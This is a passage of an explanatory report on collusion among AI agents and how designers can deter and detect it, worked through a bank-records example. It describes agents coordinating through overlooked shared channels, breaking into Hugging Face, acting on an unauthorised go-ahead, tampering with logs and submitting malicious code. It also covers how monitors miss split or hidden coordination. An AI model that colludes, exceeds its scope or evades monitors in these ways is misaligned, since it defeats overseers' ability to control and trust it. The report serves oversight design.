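For three sellers to sustain collusion, γ must be at least 2/3, and for eight, at least 7/8. The sellers have to see a price cut to punish it, but they don't have to communicate. If they notice a cut only after k rounds, the condition becomes γᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n. A delay of seven rounds makes collusion harder for three sellers by raising the minimum γ to 0.94. A designer can therefore discourage tacit collusion by publishing prices late, unless sellers can infer a cut from their own lost sales.

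Anthropic doesn't report how many times it ran the game, so it is unclear how often the agents colluded. A similar test by Huang and colleagues had less consistent results. Three sellers with a cost of 10 set prices for ten rounds, and the researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose steadily or stayed at 15 or more without undercutting. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, in none of five when the instructions also favoured long-term returns, and in three of five when they added a patient persona. Five runs per version are too few to show that the wording caused the difference. The sellers could also broadcast messages to one another, so the test cannot show what they would have done without communicating.

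### Shared resources that nobody had counted

Two incidents in 2026 showed agents coordinating across separate tasks through resources that designers had provided for other reasons.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they instead turned an internal service that supplied software into a message board. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. Together they reached milestones that they could not have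 reached alone.

The board also changed what some agents were willing to do. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task and paused, but continued after another agent, which had no authority to approve the attack, posted a go-ahead. Others read the board and refused to take part. Anderson cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may have been unusually easy to persuade.

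Difficult tasks gave the agents a reason to look for help. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI had several chances to find the channel earlier. An internal team saw an agent using the board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June also led staff to the board, but they decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the agents' activity brought the service down, and OpenAI rebuilt it, accidentally wiping the board. By 8 July the agents had made a new board. Deleting the messages had not closed the channel, because agents could still leave information where others could read it.

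OpenAI ran the evaluations without several safeguards used in its public products, including system prompts, automatic review of actions and safety classifiers. Its monitors of the models' written reasoning were also not running. In later tests, the software and system prompt used for ChatGPT could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The incident is therefore strong evidence of what agents can do through an overlooked channel, but a poor guide to how often they would do it in ordinary use.

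The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in separate runs of one cybersecurity challenge had coordinated. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that left public messages on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

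Here too the testers had removed safeguards. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation in real time. Open internet access was then standard in AISI's cyber tests but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope.

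No agent escaped AISI's sandbox, but agents did not need to escape to reach one another, because the open internet connected all the runs, even those that took place at different times. An agent could leave something online for another that had not yet started, so restarting agents with empty memories would not have separated them.

### What cutting channels can and cannot do

Removing message channels stops agents from negotiating in words, as Anthropic's sellers did over their private channel. Removing shared places to write would have made it much harder for OpenAI's agents to build on one another's discoveries. But even after both steps, agents can still learn from what they must see to do their jobs, as the sellers did from the public board.

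The bank should therefore add its shared resources to the graph. It draws a box for each, with an arrow from every agent that can change the resource and an arrow to every agent that can observe it. Any path from one agent to another is a channel, however many boxes it passes through.

| Shared resource | What could pass through it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Request log | Privacy learns which objections Fraud has dropped | Show Privacy the outcome but not who refused |
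| Working folders | One run leaves notes for another | Give each run its own folder and delete it afterwards |
| Comments on records | Agents exchange free text | Replace the comments with a short list of options |
| Public internet | Any agent can post and read | Block it for all four agents |

The change to the log makes a tacit trade harder, because Privacy can no longer tell whether Fraud or Reviewer turned down a request. Before the seventh year, though, an approved deletion still reveals that Fraud consented, and Fraud has to see each request to consent to it. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The bank can apply the same standard by assuming that its agents will use any path left on the graph.

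### The cost of isolation

Agents that cannot communicate may do worse work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular sections of the code. Using Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21.

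The raw comparison overstates the benefit of communication. The group found about 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, but it used 27 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, while they used 6.5 million. The group therefore found only about three times as many flaws per token, using about 100,000 tokens per flaw compared with 310,000 for the independent agents. About half of the group's findings also lay outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents. Within those directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw.

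Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite its much larger budget. Agents in the group could talk to each other, but they could also choose where to search, and they built tools and specialised. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the remaining difference came from communication.

Isolating agents should do more harm when none of them has all the facts, but allowing them to communicate does not guarantee that they will share what they know. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were split among them. After discussion, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while groups running on the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time. A single agent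 with all the facts was right nearly every time.

Most of the bank's records are unrelated, so ten copies of Privacy can process them without communicating with each other. But when a record is contested, Privacy may know about the customer's request and Fraud may know about an open investigation. The form should require both agents to send these facts to Reviewer, rather than rely on the agents to share them while bargaining.

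## Enforcing the rules: prevention, penalties and incentives

Fewer channels make it harder for Privacy and Fraud to strike a bad bargain, but they may still manage it, as with the weekly quota that kept the 51st customer's record in the archive. The bank therefore needs to enforce its rules. It can block a forbidden action at the interaction point, where one agent's action affects another agent or a shared resource, or it can allow the action and penalise the agent afterwards. It can also give the agents less to gain from breaking a rule.

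For deletions, the interaction point is Operator's program, which refuses any request that lacks Reviewer's approval. But a program can only refuse actions that agents take, and when Privacy leaves out the 51st request, nothing reaches Operator. Penalties and incentives matter most for such omissions and for unspoken agreements between agents.

### A town with four crimes

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, November 2026) gives the most direct comparison of refusal and punishment. It reports four studies with 79 runs in the researchers' rebuilt version of Emergence World, a simulated town where language-model agents live, work, vote and sometimes attack one another. The rebuilt version had ten agents and 39 tools, four of which let agents commit crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson. Each run lasted two or three simulated days, and every agent took one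 turn per simulated hour.

All the agents ran on one Grok model. The researchers chose Grok as the hardest case because a Grok population was the most violent in the original simulation, where all ten of its agents died within four days. They used a newer model because the original was no longer available.

They compared four arrangements:

- **No enforcement:** every action took effect.
- **Record only:** software signed and stored every action but refused none.
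- **Refusal:** software checked each action against a rule before it took effect, and rejected all four crimes.
- **Punishment:** a victim or witness could report a crime, and a proven report cost the offender Influence, the town's measure of status. In one version, a report succeeded about as often as police in New South Wales take legal action over that crime. In the other, the signed record proved every accurate report.

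The record and the rules ran on CoordX, a system for keeping shared records without a central server. Two of the three researchers designed its protocol, and all three designed the part that checks actions against rules, so they have a stake in the results. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, which makes selective reporting less likely.

### Refusal stopped the crimes, and punishment mostly did not

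In the first study, of 21 runs, no crimes occurred when the software refused forbidden actions. It blocked 87 attempts, 73 of them by one agent, Anchor, whose profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict". Signing actions without refusing any made little difference. Those runs averaged 8.7 crimes each, compared with 12.3 with no enforcement.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues had predicted that refusal would also keep the town stable, but one of the three towns collapsed because its agents ran out of energy. They had also expected towns to become unstable above a certain level of permitted crime, but found no such level. In one run that allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents used up their permitted acts of intimidation and turned to punching, so a rule against one harmful action may simply lead agents to use another.

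The second study, of 26 runs, fixed the energy problem and rewarded criminals with Influence or stolen credits. Agents in that study had to walk to a police station to report crimes and rarely did, so the third study let them report from anywhere. The table gives totals over five runs for each arrangement. Runs lasted three days in the second study and two in the third.

| Study | Arrangement | All crimes | Crimes by the nine agents other than Anchor |
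|---|---|---|---|
| Second | No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Second | Punishment, witness evidence | 267 | 18 |
| Second | Punishment, signed record | 260 | 9 |
| Second | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Third | Punishment, witness evidence | 154 | 28 |
| Third | Punishment, signed record | 118 | 11 |

Crime was not highest without enforcement, contrary to the researchers' hypothesis. They had also predicted that removing the effects of Influence would reduce crime, which was lower in three pairs of runs and higher in the other three.

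The third study tested punishment more fairly because it made reporting easier. Agents reported about a third of the crimes. The signed record proved 36 of 39 reports, while witness evidence proved 21 of 50. Crime was lower with the record in four of five pairs of runs. But punishment did not change the behavior of Anchor, which received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 233 of the 272 crimes. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict, which its profile called for. Offenders also made 32 attacks on agents who had reported them.

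The last column favours punishment more than the totals do. In both studies, the other nine agents committed fewer crimes when the signed record made proof certain. The researchers had also told those agents that "a reported crime is always proven", so either the proof or the announcement may explain the difference. Runs also varied widely, with between 2 and 123 crimes in each of the second study's five towns with punishment and a signed record.

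The penalty was also too small to deter an agent that weighed expected gains against losses. An act of intimidation gained 80 points of Influence, and the offender lost 210 if a report was proven. With a third of crimes reported, the expected loss was about 69 points with the signed record and 34 with witnesses. Even with certain proof, agents would have had to report more than 38 per cent of crimes for the expected loss to exceed the gain.

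Refusal looks better partly because it was easy to apply in the town. Using any of the four forbidden tools was plainly a crime, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure what honest agents lose when a rule is less obvious. The agents could not attack the software that checked them. They could still use permitted messages to mislead one another or conspire against a third agent, but the researchers did not count such harms. The absence of recorded crimes is therefore strong evidence that refusal works against actions a program can recognise, but it does not show whether agents colluded through permitted actions.

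### A host that cheats

In the first three studies, one honest program checked every action. The fourth study, of 20 runs, divided the ten agents among three organisations. Under the central arrangement, Anchor's organisation hosted the town, so it checked actions, kept the only log and judged reports. Under the joint arrangement, each organisation verified the signed record for itself, and an action took effect only if both other organisations accepted it.

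| Arrangement | Crimes | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Honest central host | 0 | None filed |
| Cheating central host | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Joint record, all honest | 0 | None filed |
| Joint record, one organisation cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host let its own agents commit crimes, removed the evidence and filed false reports against members of the other organisations. It upheld none of 42 genuine complaints. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against agents in the host's own organisation. Under the joint record, the same organisation vouched for its agents' crimes 79 times, and the other two organisations rejected the vouching every time.

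The researchers had scripted the cheating, and they describe these outcomes as expected from the design. They had two hypotheses about how the agents would react, and both failed. They expected the victims to give up on useless complaints by the second day, but complaints from the two honest organisations rose from 3 to 24. They also expected the victims to retaliate, but this happened in only one of five pairs of runs. No agent proposed removing a member of the cheating organisation, although the rules allowed it. A designer should not count on agents to notice or correct a dishonest supervisor.

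If joint verification requires every other organisation to accept an action, any one of them can block it, just as Fraud can block deletions when the bank requires its consent. The study did not test this drawback, because the cheating organisation never tried to obstruct honest agents in this way.

Inside the bank, a central log is enough if it is kept honestly, because the bank owns all the agents and the software that checks them. But if Alder won the contract to host the archive, its software would carry out the deletions and keep the only record of them, so the bank should hold its own signed copy and compare the two.

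### When collusion pays

A crime in the town helped one agent at another's expense, but collusion benefits all its members and continues from round to round, so a penalty has to outweigh the gains from many rounds. In the pricing game, n colluding sellers share a profit of π each round, and any one of them can take all of π once by undercutting the others. Without penalties, colluding is at least as profitable as undercutting if γ, the weight sellers give to next round's profit relative to this round's, is at least 1 − 1/n.

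Now suppose that an overseer detects the collusion with probability q in each round, fines every member F, and ends the collusion for good. The value V of colluding to each seller then satisfies:

V = π/n − qF + γ(1−q)V

The first two terms are this round's profit minus the expected fine. The last is the value of carrying on, which the seller receives only if the overseer has noticed nothing. Solving for V gives:

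V = (π/n − qF) / (1 − γ(1−q))

Let π = 30, n = 3, γ = 0.9 and q = 0.2. With no fine, colluding is worth 10/0.28, or 35.7, which is more than the 30 a seller gets by undercutting. With a fine of 10, colluding is worth only 8/0.28, or 28.6, so each seller does better to undercut and the collusion breaks down. Any fine above 8 is enough. Without a fine, the overseer would have to detect collusion in more than about 26 per cent of rounds to break it up.

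This result assumes that sellers notice a price cut immediately, never return to the high price, and earn nothing once the collusion ends. It also assumes that the chance of detection is the same in every round, that the overseer never fines an innocent seller, and that a seller that undercuts escapes the fine. Sellers are also assumed to count a fine as a loss and to calculate correctly.

The result of this example depends on the last assumption. If the overseer may also fine the undercutter in that round, undercutting is worth 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 28, slightly less than colluding, so the collusion continues.

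The owner of a penalised AI agent can also restart it under a new name. Idowu and colleagues point out that owners can copy, reset or slightly modify agents at almost no cost, and that nobody has settled when a modified agent counts as a new one. If renamed sellers resume colluding at once, detection no longer ends the collusion, and the denominator becomes 1 − γ. The table leaves the other assumptions unchanged.

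| Case | Colluding, with F = 10 | Undercutting | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercutter escapes the fine | 28.6 | 30 | Above 8 |
| Undercutter may also pay the fine | 28.6 | 28 | Above 11.1 |
| Sellers pay the fine, then resume under new names | 80 | 30 | Above 35 |
| New names also let sellers avoid the fine | 100 | 30 | No fine is enough |

Fines should therefore attach to the owner, who remains the same when the agent's name changes.

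### Escalating fines in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested penalties for collusion. Two language-model firms, instructed to maximise long-run profit, sold the same two products and decided each round how much of each to make. A product's price fell as the firms made more of it. The firms could not exchange messages, but each saw the results of up to 30 past rounds and kept notes. They could collude by dividing the market, each specialising in a different product.

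The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4. The score rose as the firms' specialisation, and the concentration of each product in one firm's hands, exceeded the levels expected from independent competitors. They used three models in six pairings, and ran 90 games under each of three sets of rules:

- **No rules.**
- **A written prohibition:** the instructions banned collusion, market division and holding back output to raise prices, and warned that someone might be watching.
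- **Escalating penalties:** a program watched output and market shares. It first issued a warning, then fined a firm 35, 75 or 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and could finally suspend it. Firms could regain good standing by diversifying.

| Result | No rules | Written prohibition | Escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
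| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The prohibition achieved almost nothing, much as Jing found when agents were only instructed to seek approval. With GPT-5 Mini running both firms, the average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties lowered the score in all six pairings. Pairing models from different developers did not reliably reduce collusion, which is another reason not to rely on differences in model family as a safeguard.

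The threat of a penalty was rarely enough by itself. The program acted in 81 of the 90 games, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests, because the researchers' score measured the same two things the program checked for, specialisation and concentration. A firm that learned to stay below the program's thresholds would have improved its score even if it had found another way to keep prices high. Total profits fell by about 16 per cent, but fines may account for part of that.

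### Why fines changed the firms but not Anchor

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state a condition for deterrence that helps to compare the two experiments:

pS ≥ Δπ

In this test, p is the probability that evidence leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion in each round. The town's penalty failed the equivalent test because its expected cost of 69 was less than the gain of 80. In the market, a program checked every round without waiting for a victim to complain, and its highest fine took a firm's entire profit.

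The agents' goals also differed. The firms had instructions to maximise profit, so a fine worked against their goal. Anchor's profile called for conflict, and a sanction created more of it. A larger penalty might therefore have deterred the other nine agents without affecting Anchor.

Each round, firms also received a notice of their status, any penalty rate and how to recover, which was to diversify across products. This advice was close to an instruction to stop dividing the market. None of the three sets of rules included the advice without the fines, so the experiment can't show how much the advice and the fines each contributed.

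The models and the offences also differed, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time. A good first test would be to put an agent with Anchor's profile into the market. On present evidence, the agent's goal and the size of the penalty seem the most likely explanations, and a designer can check both before relying on a fine.

Fraud would fail the first check because its instructions give it no reason to avoid penalty points. The bank could add one, but it would also have to tell Fraud about its penalties at the start of every run, because a restarted agent remembers nothing. Holding the fraud department responsible is simpler, since its staff remember the penalties and can rewrite the agent's instructions.

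### Contracts and mediators

A designer can also change the choice that agents face, so that cooperating is in each agent's own interest. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of doing this. One of their four games was the prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A 2, B 2 | A 0, B 3 |
| A defects | A 3, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

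Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A contract can solve this by requiring a defector to transfer 2 points to the other player, which makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other does. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 3 − 2 = 1, less than the 2 from cooperating, and cooperating with a defector yields 0 + 2 = 2, more than the 1 from also defecting.

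A mediator solves the prisoner's dilemma without payments. It plays for anyone who delegates the decision to it, cooperating if both players delegate and defecting if only one does. A player who delegates can't be exploited and never does worse than they would by defecting.

Six models proposed contracts or mediators, voted on them, and then played the games. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and scaled the results so that 0 meant everyone defected and 1 meant everyone cooperated. GPT-4o, an older model, did badly and lowered the averages. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful models became more common, scores reached at least 0.99 with each of contracts, mediators and repeated play.

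*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) found a different ranking. Its 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and had to barter for the other two. An agent could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 agents programmed to cheat. The table compares the results, with dashes where a study did not test a method separately.

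| Method | One-off games, average score | Marketplace, honest agents' total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 1,209 |
| Public reputation | 0.227 or 0.321 | 1,105 |
| Repeated play | 0.587 | – |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1,556 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 1,130 |
| Escalating penalties | – | 1,288 |
| Court for complaints | – | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | – | 685 |

Contracts did best in the games, but in the marketplace they did worse than having no method at all. The marketplace agents had to negotiate and sign each contract separately, and made 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 with no method in place. They also broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. Contracts had less room to help there because the agents met repeatedly and remembered who had cheated them.

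Ng and Shen conclude that preventing cheating works better than punishing it. Their mediator guaranteed delivery whenever both sides used it, while the court charged a fee that discouraged complaints. The penalties they adapted from Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues raised gains by only about 7 per cent.

But they ran each method only once. In a later test with the mediator, their strongest attack reduced honest agents' gains by 13.3 per cent, while a crude early attack appeared to increase them by 14 per cent. If chance can produce differences of that size, the order of the middle rows means little. The mediator's lead over the court and paid punishment is much larger, so it is more likely to be real.

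A mediator is also a central host, and protects the parties only while it is honest.

Contracts and mediators can also strengthen collusion. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, with either method, rational players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. High prices are such an outcome for sellers, who could hold a cartel together with a contract that fines anyone who cuts prices. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* lists as an open question whether these methods can support useful cooperation without also helping collusion that harms outsiders.

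The bank should therefore not let Privacy and Fraud design their own mediator and vote on it, as the agents in the games did. Privacy and Fraud may draft a contract, but it should take effect only after both departments approve it and the officer checks how it affects customers.

### Immunity for the first to confess

Competition authorities often break up cartels by offering immunity to the first member to confess. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a cartel of truck makers that the European Commission fined 2.93 billion euros in 2016. One member, MAN, revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros.

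In the pricing example, colluding is worth 28.6 and undercutting 28 when an undercutter also risks the fine, so no seller undercuts. If a seller can undercut and confess in the same round, immunity raises the value of undercutting to 30, and the collusion collapses with no increase in the fine. A reward for confessing would raise that value further.

Another proposal, by Banerjee, targets the threat of retaliation that holds a cartel together. The overseer promises that if the other sellers retaliate against the first one to cut its price, the overseer will make up that seller's lost income. In theory, this promise is enough to restore competition, and the overseer never has to pay.

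Immunity may not work well among AI agents. It relies on each member of a colluding group fearing that another will confess first. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, as when Anthropic's agents all betrayed one another simultaneously, so they might all confess or all stay silent. Tewolde reports that agents generally cooperated more when told that they were similar to their partner, even when the similarity score was arbitrary. Among colluding copies, that tendency would favour silence. These experiments did not involve confessions, so this is only a reason for caution.

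An agent could collude, confess, collect a reward and return under a new name to do it again. Idowu and colleagues also warn that members of a cartel could take turns confessing. An overseer can limit such abuse by granting each owner immunity only once, regardless of how many agents it has or what they are called, and by keeping any reward smaller than the profit from competing honestly.

Immunity for agents that confess suits explicit deals better than tacit ones, because some colluding agents may have nothing to confess. For example, the Privacy agent may have learned which objections the Fraud agent drops without ever representing this as an agreement.

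Reports also need checking, because an agent can falsely accuse a rival. At the bank, the officer should accept a report only if the request log supports it. The officer should also not reveal which agent made the report, because offenders in the town often attacked those who reported them.

### Rotation and separate supervisors

Public agencies often rotate inspectors between posts so that they do not grow too close to the firms they inspect. Idowu and colleagues suggest rotating agents' model versions, partners and supervision arrangements.

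Replacing one copy of Reviewer with another achieves only part of this. The new copy has no memory of past favours, which ends any relationship that depended on them. But it has the same habits, so an argument that persuaded the old copy will probably persuade the new one. It may also pick up an existing understanding from the request log. Rotation has more effect if the bank alternates between two models that have both passed its tests, and assigns requests so that Privacy can't predict which model will review them. A model brought in only for variety might miss more faults than the one it replaced.

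A second supervisor can make it harder for colluding agents to buy silence, provided the two supervisors act independently. Suppose a deal is worth 30 points to the colluding agents, two independent supervisors have both seen the evidence, and the overseer pays 20 points to whichever reports it first. The colluders must offer each supervisor at least 20 points, since either could collect the reward by reporting alone. The bribes would then total at least 40 points, more than the deal is worth.

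If one party controls both supervisors, however, the two together give up only one reward of 20 by staying silent. The colluders can then buy their silence for a little over 20, as they could with a single supervisor. One party may control two supervisors that have different names, so the bank should check who writes their instructions. It also shouldn't use copies of one model, since these may miss the same evidence or accept the same bribe. For an AI supervisor, a reward or a bribe is whatever its instructions lead it to value, such as a lighter workload.

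The people in charge should be independent too. Idowu and colleagues recommend that the team that tunes agents for performance should not set the thresholds for detecting collusion or decide when to impose sanctions. At the bank, neither department should be able to change the rules the officer uses to penalise that department's agent.

### The bank's penalties

The bank can now match its response to each kind of conduct.

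| Conduct | Response |
|---|---|
| Deletion without a valid request and approval | Operator's program refuses it |
| Too many requests in an hour | Software rejects the excess |
| Privacy withholds a customer's request for erasure | Software files every such request directly, so Privacy has no chance to withhold it |
| Fraud places repeated emergency holds on one record | After the second, the fraud department must sign for any further hold |
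| Privacy and Fraud follow a settlement that their departments have not approved | The officer cancels it, closes their bargaining channel for a month and tells both departments |

If the bank treats a customer's letter as the erasure request, it can prevent Privacy from blocking a deletion by failing to ask for it. Reviewer must still agree to the deletion, and so must Fraud before the seventh year. The quota deal then fails, because Privacy no longer controls how many requests go forward.

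Closing the channel is the kind of penalty that Idowu and colleagues call a capability sanction. It limits what the agents can do whether or not they regard it as a loss, so it would restrain even an agent like Anchor. But the two agents also can't arrange useful trades while the channel is closed. Closing it is the only one of the five responses that depends on the officer discovering a secret agreement.

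## Monitoring the group for collusion

The records officer needs a monitor to find a secret agreement among thousands of requests. A monitor is a program or model that looks for signs of collusion or harm and raises an alarm. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the AI security incidents of 2026 was a lack of monitoring.

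The officer can't rely on the agents to report one another. In the Hugging Face incident, which involved roughly 1,200 agents, investigators found a handful that considered alerting OpenAI but none that did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

### What a monitor can read

A monitor can read the agents' messages, track their actions and the results, or examine the models' activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

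| What the monitor reads | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Deals that agents state plainly | Understandings that nobody puts into words |
| Actions and outcomes | Patterns such as dropped objections | Plans that agents have not yet carried out |
| Activations | Goals that agents keep out of their messages | Anything in a model whose internals the overseer cannot access |

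Messages are easy to check, and an overseer who closes a channel loses that evidence. Some of the 100 agents in a DeepMind study cheated, and The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* argues that cutting off their communication would have removed the means of auditing them without preventing the cheating. Agents can also hide signals in ordinary-looking text, so a monitor that reads only messages will never be able to detect everything.

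Agents' actions can reveal collusion that their messages do not. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), agents playing a bluffing game could adopt tools that helped them collude. After adopting them, the colluders challenged other players far less often but bluffed about as much as before. A monitor that looked only for lies would have missed the main sign. Play changed less in games without the tools, so the drop in challenges was probably not just a change over time.

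Monitoring agents' actions depends on accurate records. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs, which is one more reason to deny the bank's agents access to its log.

Developers can read the activations of their own models, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read that model's activations, as the University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* points out. A bank that rents a closed model over the internet cannot read its activations.

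### Why checking one agent at a time is not enough

Harm can come from how several agents' work combines. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives a worked example of three customer-support teams, each with its own monitor. Each monitor's figures are close to normal, yet the teams are passing 8,100 cases a week in circles among themselves. The teams are not colluding, but separate monitors can miss a deal between agents in the same way.

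Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove a limit on any monitor that sees one piece of work at a time:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ ε

Here ε measures how different harmful and harmless pieces look to the monitor, from 0 if they are indistinguishable to 1 if they never look alike. If ε is 0.02 and the monitor flags 1 per cent of harmless pieces, it can catch at most 3 per cent of the harmful ones, however capable it is.

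They also tested a trained detector on harmful material divided into pieces, measuring its performance by AUROC, the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detector scored 0.82 to 0.84 while the pieces still contained suspicious traces, and about 0.5 once each piece looked ordinary. Joining the pieces into one text did not help, but a monitor that checked whether the pieces fitted together scored 1.

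The bank should therefore merge its agents' logs into one chronological record. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes such a record for a deployer that controls every agent, with each internal message appearing once as sent and once as received. If Alder hosted the archive with its own agents, the bank would see only part of the record. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap and recommend that the organisations involved share incident reports.

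### Statistical screens on prices and bids

Competition authorities have long looked for collusion in outcomes. A statistical screen compares a measure that collusion would change with the value competition would normally produce. For example, if three firms usually submit bids such as 90, 100 and 110 and then start bidding 99, 100 and 101, the standard deviation falls from 10 per cent of the average bid to 1 per cent. Authorities also look for firms that take turns winning, or power producers that hold back capacity at the same time.

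Idowu and colleagues report that screens combined with machine learning can separate competitive from collusive tenders, sometimes even when only some bidders collude. But bids may also bunch together because the firms have similar costs. Authorities therefore treat a suspicious pattern as a reason to audit the firms, not as proof of collusion.

The same approach can expose the carve-up of small and large accounts. The bank's monthly figures for early deletions might change like this:

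| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy's requests on small accounts | 500 | 500 |
| Fraud refuses consent | 200 (40%) | 10 (2%) |
| Privacy's requests on large accounts | 500 | 20 |
| Fraud refuses consent | 200 (40%) | 8 (40%) |

A monitor that saw only Fraud's decisions would find fewer refusals, which might mean Privacy was sending better requests. A monitor that saw only Privacy's requests would find fewer on large accounts, perhaps because fewer of those accounts had been closed for five years. Seen together, the changes look like a trade, especially if both began in the same week.

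The trade could also be legitimate. The departments' own agreement on records with and without fraud alerts would produce a similar pattern, so the screen has to account for every agreement they have approved.

### What screens need in order to work on agents

A screen for collusion needs a complete log that links each action to an agent and its owner, and a baseline of how the agents behave when they are not colluding. Idowu and colleagues warn that nobody may know what competitive behaviour looks like in a new use of AI. The bank can make a rough baseline by having Privacy and Fraud handle a sample of past requests without a bargaining channel or access to the request log. The bank must also allow for agents that act alike without coordinating, since copies of one model often make the same choice.

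A mistake in the comparison can produce convincing but false evidence of collusion. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, analysed the records of a small German wiki that thousands of agents, identifying themselves as OpenAI models, had used as a message board for six weeks. The test counted pairs of edits that different agents made to the same page within 24 hours, then repeated the count with the agents' names shuffled. Chance would produce the first result only about once in 2,000 trials. But Murtuza's code had already discarded every pair of edits by a single agent, so the original count was the maximum possible and shuffling could never raise it.

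After Murtuza corrected this, 88.55 per cent of 27,162 pairs involved different agents, a smaller share than when the names were shuffled. The timing mostly reflected single agents making several edits in a row. Yet the agents were plainly coordinating, because 4,320 of the 13,692 edits contained language typical of agents relaying information. A search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33 of these. Murtuza found the rest by reading samples and then searching for the words the agents actually used.

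The bank's officer should therefore read a sample of the log before choosing what the screen will count, and should not clear two agents just because one statistic looks normal. Murtuza also advises against removing rarely active agents before looking for suspicious behaviour. Doing so at the bank could discard most of the short-lived copies of Privacy.

### Reading activations with a probe

Activation probes, like those Gorbett and colleagues used to read models' verdicts on claims, can also be trained to recognise signs of collusion. A typical one works as follows:

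1. Record a model's activations at a fixed point, such as the end of each message.
2. Rescale them so that each number has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training examples.
3. Train the classifier on examples labelled "colluding" or "honest". Its weights give a direction, d, that best separates the two.
4. Score a new agent by s = z · d, where z is the agent's rescaled activations. A higher score means the agent looks more like the colluders in training.

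The monitor then has to combine the scores into a verdict on the group. One method, Peak Suspicion, takes the highest score. Another, Deception Split, assumes two colluders among four agents and subtracts the average of the lower two scores from the average of the higher two:

| Agents' scores | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, 1.9, 0.2, −0.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 2.1, 0.1, 0.0, −0.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

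Peak Suspicion gives the groups the same score, while Deception Split is higher for the group in which two agents stand out. Another method, Activation Alignment, measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using d.

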